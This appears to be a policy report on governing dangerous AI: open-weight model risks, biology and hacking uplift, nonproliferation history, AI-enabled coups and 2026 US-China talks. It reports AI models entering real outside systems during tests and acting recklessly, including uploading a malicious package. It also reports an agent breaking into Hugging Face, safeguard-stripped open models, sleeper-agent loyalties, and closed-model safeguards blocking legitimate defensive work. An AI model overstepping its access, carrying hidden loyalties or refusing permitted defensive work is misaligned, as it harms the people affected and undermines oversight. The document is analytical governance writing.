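| **Release the weights** | Get a model whose safeguards they can remove | Have little left to steal | Lose their monopoly on the model |
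| **Watch staff closely** | Receive fewer leaks | Find theft harder | Can identify and silence whistleblowers |
| **Admit outside inspectors** | Have more people to bribe or hack | Find misconduct harder to hide | Face scrutiny, if the inspectors are independent |

### How open weights move the point of control

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and cut off the user. Between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic disrupted malicious use of its Claude models in seven areas, including hacking, fraud and biology (Anthropic, 2026). Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports that Anthropic banned the accounts in its five biology case studies. The company can report only the cases it caught, so outsiders don't know how many it missed.

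None of this is possible when someone runs an open-weight model on a private computer, and versions altered to stop refusing requests are easy to find. The model-sharing platform Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under a term for this kind of alteration, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. A developer that discovers a danger after release can publish a safer version but can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.

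The last reliable chance to control an open-weight model therefore comes before its release. After that, control depends on sites that distribute models, cloud computing companies, and suppliers of the physical materials an attacker needs. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after release, but only at the right chokepoints.

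In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, put the best open models 4 to 7 months behind closed ones in hacking ability, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The open models were also cheaper to run. A long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and $85 with the closed models it roughly matched.

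Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a gap of 6 to 7 months in hacking ability for October, based on a newer Z.ai model and different tests. For January to May, Epoch AI found an average gap of four months across a broader range of abilities.

AISI describes the gap as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. A few months may be enough to repair a piece of software, but it is very little time to prepare for a new disease. In 2020, the first approval of a thoroughly tested coronavirus vaccine came about 11 months after the virus's genetic sequence was published, and that was exceptionally fast.

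### How much help the models give

The evidence of danger is stronger for hacking than for biology. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as a leading closed model released four months earlier. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused when testers asked it to develop working attacks on software (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026).

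Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, a larger Chinese model released in July, scored 32 percent on a test of this skill, against 24 percent for GLM-5.2. But TechInformed reports that in attempts on 41 different flaws, Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, whereas the strongest closed models did so on about 20. The testers had switched off some of the closed models' safeguards, so these results compare the models' abilities rather than what an ordinary customer could do with them. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks.

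Criminals already use open models. Researchers at the security company CrowdStrike found that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*). The finding doesn't show how many of those attacks would have failed without the model.

In biology, models clearly help beginners with written work. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for one difficult virology procedure as those with only the internet. It also reports that models were more useful than specialists with PhDs for working out why an experiment had failed. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate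 as those without it on tasks done entirely on a computer.

Laboratory work is harder. In a randomised trial with models from mid-2025, about 5 percent of novices with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with about 7 percent of those with only the internet, a difference that was not statistically significant. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that a large effect was unlikely, although the AI group showed signs of doing modestly better on individual tasks. The trial could easily have missed a smaller benefit because so few people in either group completed all three tasks, and today's models are much better than those it tested.

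CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often than American models did. It measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. AISI's estimate of how far open models trail covers only hacking, so the gap in dangerous biology is much less certain.

### Limits on release, or openness and better defences

The case for coordinated limits is that if American developers withhold a dangerous model and a Chinese developer publishes an equally capable one, attackers everywhere can use it. In a July statement for Anthropic, chief executive Dario Amodei proposed mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. He opposed banning American businesses from using Chinese open models, since a ban wouldn't stop terrorists from using them. He wrote that testing would have to be global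 and include China to work.

More than 270 companies and organisations have signed Microsoft's letter supporting open-weight models, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They accept that nobody can control a model after its release, but argue that defenders need tools as good as the attackers', that outsiders find flaws a developer might miss or hide, and that relying on a few closed providers would create single points of failure.

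An incident at Hugging Face supports their point about defenders. After an agent built on OpenAI's models broke into its systems, the company tried to investigate with closed models, but their safeguards mistook the work for an attack and blocked it. Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 instead, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Developers could solve this by giving vetted defenders fewer restrictions, as Anthropic has done with its Mythos Preview model. But then an AI company decides who counts as a defender, and it may leave out a small hospital or a foreign critic.

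The case for limiting AI models is weaker where defenders can respond quickly. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers within days, though many owners install it late. Epoch AI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Faster updates would reduce that danger without any limit on models. No comparable remedy exists for a new virus, so the case for limits is much stronger for models that could help someone make a biological weapon.

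The fear that strict rules would entrench the largest companies applies to open models too. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, is among those who have raised it, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it would gain from rules that kept free competitors off the market. A rule that applied only to models that tests showed to be highly dangerous would exempt most open models and be harder to abuse in this way. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system, even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech.

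China has started to limit AI model releases for its own reasons. In July, President Xi was still urging developers to encourage open source, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). By November, Tencent and Moonshot had weakened the hacking abilities of new models before releasing them, and Alibaba had released its latest Qwen model without the weights. Ding and Anderson link these decisions to a Commerce Ministry proposal to ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks.

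The United States and China could therefore end up with similar limits without signing an agreement. But an export ban only keeps a capability from foreigners, so Chinese security agencies could still use it. The White House's voluntary testing framework reportedly doesn't cover open models, so an American developer could release the kind of model that a Chinese developer now holds back.

### Earlier efforts against terrorists and smugglers

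Governments have decades of experience keeping dangerous technology from groups that don't sign treaties. One such group, the Japanese religious movement Aum Shinrikyo, had money, scientists and its own chemical plant. Its sarin attacks in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed about 20 people and injured thousands.

Aum also tried to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin, apparently without harming anyone. Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed former members for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011) and found that the group's biologists lacked hands-on knowledge they couldn't get from books. Current models are good at helping with failed experiments, and that help might have mattered more to Aum's biologists than it does to a novice. Trials that test only beginners could therefore underestimate the danger from a well-funded group.

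Late in 1994 Japanese police found chemical traces of sarin near an Aum compound, but they were wary of acting against a registered religion, and no Japanese law specifically banned making sarin. They planned a large raid for March 22, 1995, but Aum attacked the subway on March 20. An agreement between great powers would have done little to prevent this, because the failure was in one country's laws and policing.

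A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani uranium enrichment specialist, was an insider who became an international supplier. He took centrifuge designs from the Dutch company where he worked in the 1970s and later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, using middlemen and workshops in countries with weak export controls, including Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates. The Pakistani state, which had given Khan his laboratory, also protected him. After he confessed in 2004, the president pardoned him, and the government never let foreign investigators question him directly.

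The United States launched the Proliferation Security Initiative in 2003 to stop shipments like his. Five months earlier, the Spanish navy had boarded a ship carrying North Korean missiles to Yemen and had to release the ship because no law allowed anyone to seize the missiles. Countries that join the initiative promise to search suspicious cargo under their existing laws and to share intelligence. More than 100 have endorsed it, including Russia, but China has not.

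In October 2003 American and British officials had a German-owned ship diverted to Italy, where they found centrifuge parts from Khan's network bound for Libya. Two months later Libya gave up its nuclear programme. The Bush administration credited the initiative, although former officials later described the operation as separate. A few countries could stop the shipment without universal agreement because they had good intelligence and the ship's owner cooperated. This method suits chips much better than software, because nobody can intercept a model's weights at sea.

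In April 2004 the UN Security Council went further and unanimously adopted Resolution 1540. The resolution requires every state, including those that never joined the relevant treaties, to ban private groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and to control the materials used to make them. This fills the kind of legal gap that Japan had in 1995.

States have carried out the resolution unevenly. Most have reported to the committee that oversees it, and many now ban the weapons themselves. Far fewer keep good track of dangerous materials or police their exports, and controls on biological materials lag behind the others. Some governments lack the money and trained staff, while others see more urgent problems. The committee can match them with donors but cannot punish them. A similar resolution on AI could pass quickly if the five permanent members agreed, but it would do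 little in countries unable to enforce it.

Companies that make DNA to order control a more promising chokepoint. Someone with a digital design for a virus still needs physical genetic material, and suppliers can check both the sequence and the customer. In 2009 several of these companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Its members promise to make both checks and have estimated that they hold about 80 percent of the world's gene synthesis capacity.

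Voluntary screening of DNA orders has large gaps. Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 suppliers had shipped them disguised pieces of the 1918 influenza virus, in a test that the FBI had approved. The pieces were harmless on their own. The American government told federally funded researchers that year to buy only from suppliers that screen, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the rule.

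Sharing information would improve screening more than small gains in accuracy would. If each supplier caught 90 percent of dangerous orders, a buyer who tried ten suppliers would have a 65 percent chance of finding one that filled the order. If the first refusal led the police to stop the buyer, the chance would fall to 10 percent. Screening also works whether the buyer got help from an open model, a closed one or a textbook, so governments could tighten it without settling the debate over open weights.

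### When the enforcers are the danger

Stricter control of models protects against outsiders but gives more power to whoever holds the models. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize a government. Anyone who attempts a coup today needs soldiers to obey orders and officials to keep the state running, and any of them may refuse. AI systems that can do their jobs would remove the need for their cooperation.

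Such refusals mattered in South Korea in December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many soldiers held back, which machines built to obey the president might not have done. Lawmakers got inside and voted 190 to 0 to end martial law within about three hours of the declaration.

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could make a coup easier. A head of state or chief executive could replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to one person. Someone could build a secret loyalty into AI systems, which might spread as each generation of AI helps to create the next. Or a few people could have sole access to the best models for hacking, planning and weapons design, and use them before anyone else caught up.

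There is some experimental evidence that AI models could hold secret loyalties. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) showed that a model trained to misbehave after a particular trigger could keep doing so after standard safety training. But the hidden behaviour was simple, and a lasting plot would be much harder to build and conceal. A coup would also need physical force, which people still mostly control. The danger depends heavily on how far armies and police forces automate, and on whether other groups have models of similar strength.

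An international agreement could concentrate power in a similar way. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which privileges five nuclear states, was originally due to last 25 years. Other members had some leverage because they could threaten to let it lapse, but they gave up that threat in 1995 by extending the treaty indefinitely. MIRI's draft treaty on superintelligence would privilege the United States and China by giving them vetoes on its executive council.

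Two governments in that position could deny chips to an economic competitor and call it a safety measure. They could also excuse each other's military projects. Their rivalry would make some abuses less likely, since each would want to expose the other, but it wouldn't protect other countries from rules that suited both. Supporters of MIRI's draft can reply that it is less one-sided than the nuclear treaty because it bans superintelligence for the council's members too. A fixed end date, with renewal by a vote of all members, would give the other countries a lasting way to hold the council to that ban.

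The UN's weapons inspections in Iraq show that an enforcer can also abuse access gained for a legitimate purpose. The Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, in 1991 to find and destroy Iraq's banned weapons. Governments lent it many of its experts, and it relied on American equipment and intelligence. In March 1999, Barton Gellman reported in the Washington Post that American agencies had used the commission's remote cameras for three years as cover for devices that intercepted Iraqi military communications. The commission's leaders reportedly didn't know.

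The spying helped one member of the Security Council at the expense of the inspections. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of working for Washington and could now say it had been right. The United States and Britain had bombed Iraq in December 1998, reportedly hitting several units that protected Saddam Hussein, and UNSCOM never went back. Inspectors in an AI data centre would face the same suspicion, and with better reason, since they might be close to model weights worth billions of dollars.

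### Checks on the enforcers

One remedy is to require several parties to consent before anyone uses a dangerous power, such as shutting down another country's chips or running a model without safeguards. The number of parties and the voting rule both matter. Suppose each party would approve an abusive request one time in ten and a justified one nine times in ten.

| Who must agree | Abuses that go ahead | Justified requests that fail |
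|---|---|---|
| One party | 10 percent | 10 percent |
| Both of two | 1 percent | 19 percent |
| Any three of five | 0.9 percent | 0.9 percent |

Requiring three votes out of five does better on both counts than giving two parties a veto each, but this calculation assumes that the five decide independently. If three of them depend on the United States for their defence, the US government may in effect control the outcome. A consent requirement also works only if nobody can use the power without consent, which takes locks in the hardware or software as well as a promise.

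Making inspectors answerable to more than one state has had some success. After the spying scandal, the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new body whose inspectors were UN employees instead of experts on loan. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but gave them none in return. Between November 2002 and March 2003, the inspectors found no evidence that Iraq had revived its banned programmes, and later searches confirmed this. The United States and Britain invaded anyway. Independence made the findings more reliable but gave the inspectors no power over the Council's strongest members.

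Legislative approval is most useful when leaders need it beforehand. In 2019 Congress voted to end American support for the Saudi-led war in Yemen and to block arms sales to Saudi Arabia. President Trump vetoed both measures, and Congress lacked the two-thirds majorities needed to override him. If the law had required a vote before the support began, the president would have needed a majority in Congress to start it. A legislature could require prior approval for military uses of the most powerful AI models. This would help less when the leader's party controls the legislature, or when lawmakers don't know that a project exists.

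California's SB 53 protects some whistleblowers at large AI developers who report catastrophic risks to the authorities. People who work on secret government projects usually have to report through official channels, which can fail when a leader controls them. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who investigate misconduct inside federal agencies. A right to report directly to a legislative committee would be harder for one leader to block.

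Protecting whistleblowers conflicts with preventing theft, because a security team may be unable to tell a worker who copies files to expose a crime from one who copies them to sell. Secure channels that let workers report misconduct without taking model weights would ease the conflict, but they would be of little use if AI systems had replaced most of the staff who might have spoken up. Davidson and colleagues therefore also want outside experts to audit models for secret loyalties and several groups to have access to the strongest models, even though wider access gives thieves more places to steal them from.

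## What has brought rival powers to agree, and where the United States and China stand

Shared limits on dangerous models and outside checks on the enforcers both depend on rival governments agreeing to them. Nuclear diplomacy suggests that agreement is more likely when both sides recognise the same danger, give up about as much by holding back, and can check what the other does. Agreement also seems more likely when leaders can win over their own generals and legislators, and when both sides act before the technology spreads to countries outside the talks. An early failure and a later, partial success illustrate these conditions, although two cases can't prove that any of them is essential.

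### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, ten months after the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the American envoy Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan for controlling atomic energy. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous activity, starting with uranium mines, and inspect all countries for secret work. No country could veto the punishment of a violator. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and get rid of the few it had.

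Five days later the Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order, in which countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out controls. The Soviet Union also refused to give up its veto. That December the UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan couldn't work without Soviet cooperation. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

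Both governments understood how destructive the bomb was, and only one country had it. The obstacles were what each side would have to give up and how compliance would be checked. Baruch's timetable would have opened Soviet territory to inspectors and ended the Soviet programme while the United States still had its bombs, and American scientists would have permanently kept their knowledge of how to build them. Gromyko's timetable would have disarmed the United States before anyone could tell whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb. Satellites didn't exist yet, so checking meant sending foreigners all over a closed country.

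Domestic politics made agreement harder. In August 1946 Congress passed a law that stopped the government from sharing nuclear secrets even with Britain, which had helped build the bomb. Historians disagree about whether better terms could have succeeded. Stalin had ordered a crash programme within weeks of Hiroshima, and he might not have accepted any agreement that left him without a bomb.

The episode suggests that acting early has a drawback. When a technology is new, one country often has a large lead, so a freeze harms its rival much more. Waiting can make the harm more equal, but it also gives other countries time to catch up.

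### The Partial Test Ban Treaty

In 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one of them died. Scientists later found radioactive strontium from nuclear tests in children's teeth. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began negotiating a test ban in 1958 but couldn't agree on how to police underground tests, because scientists couldn't always tell a small one from an earthquake with their instruments. By early 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would allow no more than three.

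The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the superpowers close to nuclear war. One of Khrushchev's messages during the crisis took about 12 hours to reach President Kennedy. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct hotline. In July negotiators in Moscow took less than two weeks to finish the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, so the treaty did not require inspections. Each side could detect most of the banned tests from outside the other's borders, for example by sampling the air for fallout.

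The two superpowers gave up about the same under the treaty. Both had just finished large series of tests, and both could keep testing underground. Kennedy won over his generals by promising a vigorous underground programme, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. France and China refused to join. China exploded its first bomb the following year and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1980, but fallout still dropped sharply because the countries responsible for most of it had stopped testing there.

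The Cuban missile crisis didn't produce the treaty by itself. The United States and Britain had proposed a similar partial ban in August 1962, two months before the crisis, and the Soviet Union had rejected it. The fright probably made Soviet leaders more willing to accept such a ban. Their worsening quarrel with China may have helped too.

The public release of a model is the closest AI equivalent to a nuclear test in the atmosphere. If a Chinese developer publishes a model's weights, American testers can download them and measure what the model can do without entering a Chinese laboratory, and Chinese testers can do the same with American models. A joint rule against releasing models above a certain level of hacking ability would therefore be fairly easy to check. Like the test ban, it would still leave each side free to continue development in secret.

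### Talks between Trump and Xi in 2026

President Trump and President Xi met three times between May and November 2026. During the first meeting, in Beijing in mid-May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep powerful AI models away from non-state actors. But the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit, which covers aircraft, beef and rare earths, doesn't mention AI. The leaders signed nothing on AI, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026).

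The United States and China agreed in Washington in late September to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel to communicate about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence". The Trump administration now uses this term for AI in general, not only for the systems that MIRI's draft treaty would ban.

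The American statement didn't define an incident, and it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Both governments also played down what the dialogue might become. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). China's foreign ministry welcomed the dialogue but wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua, 2026, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*).

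On November 10 Bessent said in a speech that he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. He added that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later the Commerce Department announced its restrictions on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies, and two Chinese ministries objected.

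Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The first rule would cover a drone choosing a target, but the second might not.

No written statement from the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports Xi's call for AI to remain under human control but doesn't mention a rule for armed forces. The two countries were more precise in November 2024, when President Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both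 governments put this in writing.

None of these steps legally binds either country. The dialogue and the incident channel are political promises that both governments have published. The exchange of testing practices is something the United States expects, and the military understanding rests on an official's description of a conversation.

A separate memorandum on preventing military crises, which China announced in September, was still unfinished in early December. Progress had been slow because American officials disagreed among themselves, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami on December 14 and 15, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026).

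Britain takes over the G20 presidency at that summit. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the group to adopt an AI safety pact in Manchester in November 2027, according to a Politico story summarised in enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*. Burnham would need consent from both the United States and China, and the United States has already asked the G20 not to govern AI.

### Whether the conditions for agreement exist

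The two governments recognise some of the same dangers. Neither wants terrorists to have powerful models, and an AI system that escaped human control could harm both. But in June Bessent said America's biggest AI risk was China getting ahead (Seth 2026, in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). After the Shenzhen meeting he blamed AI-based attacks on Chinese models and argued that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead (Frudd 2026, in *Bessent*). If each government thinks the other's AI is the main danger, it has a reason to speed up its own development.

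Chinese officials and state media talk more about losing control of AI. In November an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Trump said after the September summit that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). In November he said he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations", but not rules that would destroy trillions of dollars of value.

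This contrast is smaller than it looks, because Xi has also rejected calls to slow development, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026). The Qiushi essay shows that Chinese officials can discuss extinction openly, which makes a future agreement easier to explain at home, but it doesn't commit the government to anything. A country that is behind also has less to lose by praising restraint, since a pause would hold back the leading country too.

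Restraint would therefore burden the two countries unequally. A permanent freeze would preserve America's lead, while a slowdown by the United States alone would lose it. Trump said in September that the lead was at least a year and that "when you're leading, you don't open it up". Many Americans who favour a slowdown want a larger lead first. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, the GovAI researcher Qian reports asking people in Washington how large it would have to be, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian argues that selective evidence of Chinese progress keeps people afraid of losing, regardless of how AI models perform on tests. If so, better export controls won't make American leaders feel safe enough to slow down.

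Both leaders also face constraints at home. An American treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, and Trump's officials are divided over China. A promise from Trump alone might not outlast his presidency, which ends in January 2029. Xi faces no such vote, but any agreement with inspections would require Chinese security agencies to open data centres to foreigners. Chatham House, a British think tank, argues that China can't accept outside access to confidential model weights and training methods.

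Conditions for an agreement are probably better now than they will be later, because only two countries lead in AI and few companies make the chips. Control of nuclear weapons was even more concentrated in 1946, but that wasn't enough to produce an agreement.

### Models that broke into real companies' systems

Alarming incidents might make governments more willing to cooperate, and several occurred in 2026. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google entered real outside systems during tests. Anthropic disclosed four such cases between July 30 and September 9. It had told its Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one case, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly,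 but it found no attempt to hide their actions.

The incidents seem to have influenced domestic politics more than diplomacy. The break-in at Hugging Face led two members of Congress to introduce the AI Kill Switch Act. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on December 3 the companies that had signed Trump's voluntary accord agreed to announce a process by the end of the year for ensuring that models don't access systems "in unexpected ways". Such access closely matches what went wrong in the summer, but the White House didn't give the incidents as its reason.

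A change in either government's position on an international agreement is harder to find. American officials proposed the alert channel in September, after most of the disclosures, but Bessent had already promised talks on safe practices in May. Trump refused to slow down when the incidents were recent. The companies reacted more strongly. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI announced slowdowns in September, although Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead (ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026)).

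One explanation is that the incidents did too little damage. They happened during tests, the developers could stop the models, and nobody died. A government could reasonably treat them as company security failures that better procedures would fix. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that deadly AI mistakes would keep happening "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider".

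### Waiting for a crisis

Chatham House makes a similar argument about AI governance as a whole. It considers binding cooperation on many issues close to impossible today, because the United States and China are competing for supremacy, other countries want access to the technology, and international institutions can't force anyone to comply. It expects rapid progress only when inaction becomes too damaging, perhaps after AI failures freeze financial markets or an autonomous weapon forces a deadly response. A crisis forces faster decisions and weakens the people who would block them.

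Its examples include the Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 1986. The Soviet Union said nothing publicly until workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later. By September governments had adopted a convention that requires members to notify others of accidents that could spread dangerous radiation across borders. Unlike the announcement of the AI incident channel, the convention specifies which accidents members must report and what information they must share.

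But crises don't reliably lead to agreement. The Baruch Plan failed despite the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945. An AI disaster could also increase hostility if each government blamed the other's models, or if one concluded that only a stronger AI could protect it. Chatham House warns that rules written in a crisis may be badly designed unless governments and institutions have prepared beforehand. The test ban supports the case for preparing, since negotiators had worked on the subject for more than four years before the Cuban missile crisis.

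Another reason not to wait, according to Barnett, is that a crisis could arrive after governments have lost the means to act. For example, nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, so governments may recognise a point of no return only after passing it.

Barnett also describes how restraint could become politically harder. People may come to depend on AI for their work, health care and companionship. AI companies may gain more influence and use their own models to persuade the public. Major powers may refuse inspections or lack the will to punish violations. Power may spread to countries that follow neither Washington nor Beijing. The United States and China may also go to war, which would make even basic talks impossible.

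Barnett considers company influence, refusal of inspections and lack of deterrence reversible, but thinks dependence on AI and geopolitical change would be difficult to undo. A disaster might therefore persuade a government to admit inspectors within weeks. But admitting them couldn't undo what had happened while they were kept out, such as the training of a dangerous model whose copies nobody can find.

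As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that each year there is a 20 percent chance of a crisis that makes an agreement possible and a 10 percent chance that governments lose the means to enforce it. If these chances stay the same, the crisis comes first about two times in three. Preparation that halves the chance of losing those means, such as tracking chips, raises this to about four times in five. Some crises would themselves be the disaster that an agreement was meant to prevent. Still, preparation is worthwhile because it helps whether agreement comes through a crisis or through ordinary diplomacy.

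### Whether modest cooperation is worth having

Supporters of hotlines and shared tests think these measures can be useful without a treaty. If an American model broke into a Chinese power company during a badly configured test, officials in Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack. A quick, credible explanation over a hotline could prevent retaliation. Sharing test methods could also help each government find dangers in its own models, whatever the other does with the information.

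Small steps can also prepare for larger ones. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, told CBS News that working-level contacts could make stability less dependent on the two leaders' friendship. Barnett recommends that the countries tell each other where their main AI data centres are and what their unreleased models can do, to build trust and help them judge when restraint is necessary. Common tests would help with any later limit on capabilities, because negotiators can't agree on a threshold that each side measures differently.

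Critics fear that such measures give false comfort. Chatham House warns that recent governance efforts may document the rivalry between countries without changing it. After the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the public lost interest once the fallout had gone, but the United States went on to carry out most of its roughly 1,000 nuclear tests. Governments didn't adopt a ban on all nuclear tests until 1996, and it still hasn't taken effect. Trump's talk of "joint guardrails" could similarly make the public lose interest in AI oversight if voters believe that the problem is under control.

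A channel can also fail in a crisis. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. An AI incident would add another difficulty, because the government making the call might not know what its own company's model had done.

These objections are strongest against promises that nobody can test, such as the Shenzhen understanding. They are weaker against the incident channel, which would reduce one danger even if the race continued. Its value depends on details that the two governments could settle without a treaty. They could agree that any unauthorised entry by a model into the other country's networks counts as an incident, set a deadline for reporting it, and hold regular drills to check whether anyone answers.
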